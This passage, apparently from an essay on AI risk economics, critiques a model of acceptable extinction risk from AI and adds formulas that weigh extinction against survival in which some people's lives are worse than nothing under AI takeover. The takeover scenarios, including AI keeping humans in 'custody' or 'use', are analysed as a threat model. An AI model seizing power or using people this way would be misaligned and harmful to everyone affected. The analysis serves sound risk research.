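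The one in 100,000 also depends on an assumption about how much people consume when AI takes over. The published results imply that they already consume about 47,000 times the minimum, so wellbeing is about 0.99998 and more wealth can hardly improve it. If people started at 100 times the minimum, the same formula would allow a risk of about 0.5%, several hundred times higher. The abstract of the April 2026 revision by Growiec and Prettner still supports substantial spending on AI safety, but it no longer includes the claim that people would sometimes prefer not to develop such an AI.

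The model has no lives worse than death. Anyone whose consumption falls below the minimum simply dies, and wellbeing is never negative. To include bad survival, let *V* be the value of the good AI future, *W* the value of a future without an AI takeover, and −*B* the value of a future in which people's lives are worse than nothing. Extinction still has a value of zero. If extinction has probability *e* and bad survival has probability *b*, the planner is indifferent to the gamble when:

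(1 − *e* − *b*) × *V* − *b* × *B* = *W*

Rearranging gives:

*e* + *b* × (1 + *B*/*V*) = 1 − *W*/*V*

The right-hand side is the extinction risk the planner would accept if bad survival were impossible, such as the 45% above. If a bad future is as bad as the good one is good, *B*/*V* is 1, and each percentage point of bad survival counts as much as two points of extinction. A 10% chance of bad survival would then lower the acceptable extinction risk from 45% to 25%. If *B*/*V* were 9, a 5% chance of bad survival would be too much even with no extinction risk.

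A simpler formula applies when AI is going to take over anyway and the choice is between extinction and survival. Let *q* be the share of survivors whose lives are worse than nothing, *H* the average badness of those lives, and *G* the average goodness of the others. Survival is better for the people concerned, on average, if:

*H*/*G* < (1 − *q*) / *q*

If *q* is 10%, extinction would be better only if the bad lives were more than nine times as bad as the good lives are good. At the person-weighted figure of 66%, they would only have to be about half as bad. Whether we count futures or people can therefore reverse the conclusion.

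The right *q* depends on the policy. Suppose developers could train AI systems to care slightly about people, and this would turn some extinctions into survival. Then *q* should be the share in those *additional* futures, which may be worse than average. If 70% of them were light custody and 30% were use, the earlier shares would give (0.70 × 3%) + (0.30 × 60%), or about 20%. The break-even ratio would be four instead of nine.

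The formula leaves out a good reason to favour survival, which is that bad conditions may later improve but extinction is permanent. The formula also leaves out animals and digital minds. Some people will reject adding one person's misery to another's happiness. *q* would also differ from the estimated share of people who would prefer not to exist if some people misjudged their lives or could not judge them at all.

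These formulas can inform a society's choices about how to build and govern AI, but they are no guide to whether any person should go on living. An uncertain future is not a reason for anyone to end their life, and the formulas contain no information about how a particular person's life will go, because they average over imagined people in futures that may never happen.
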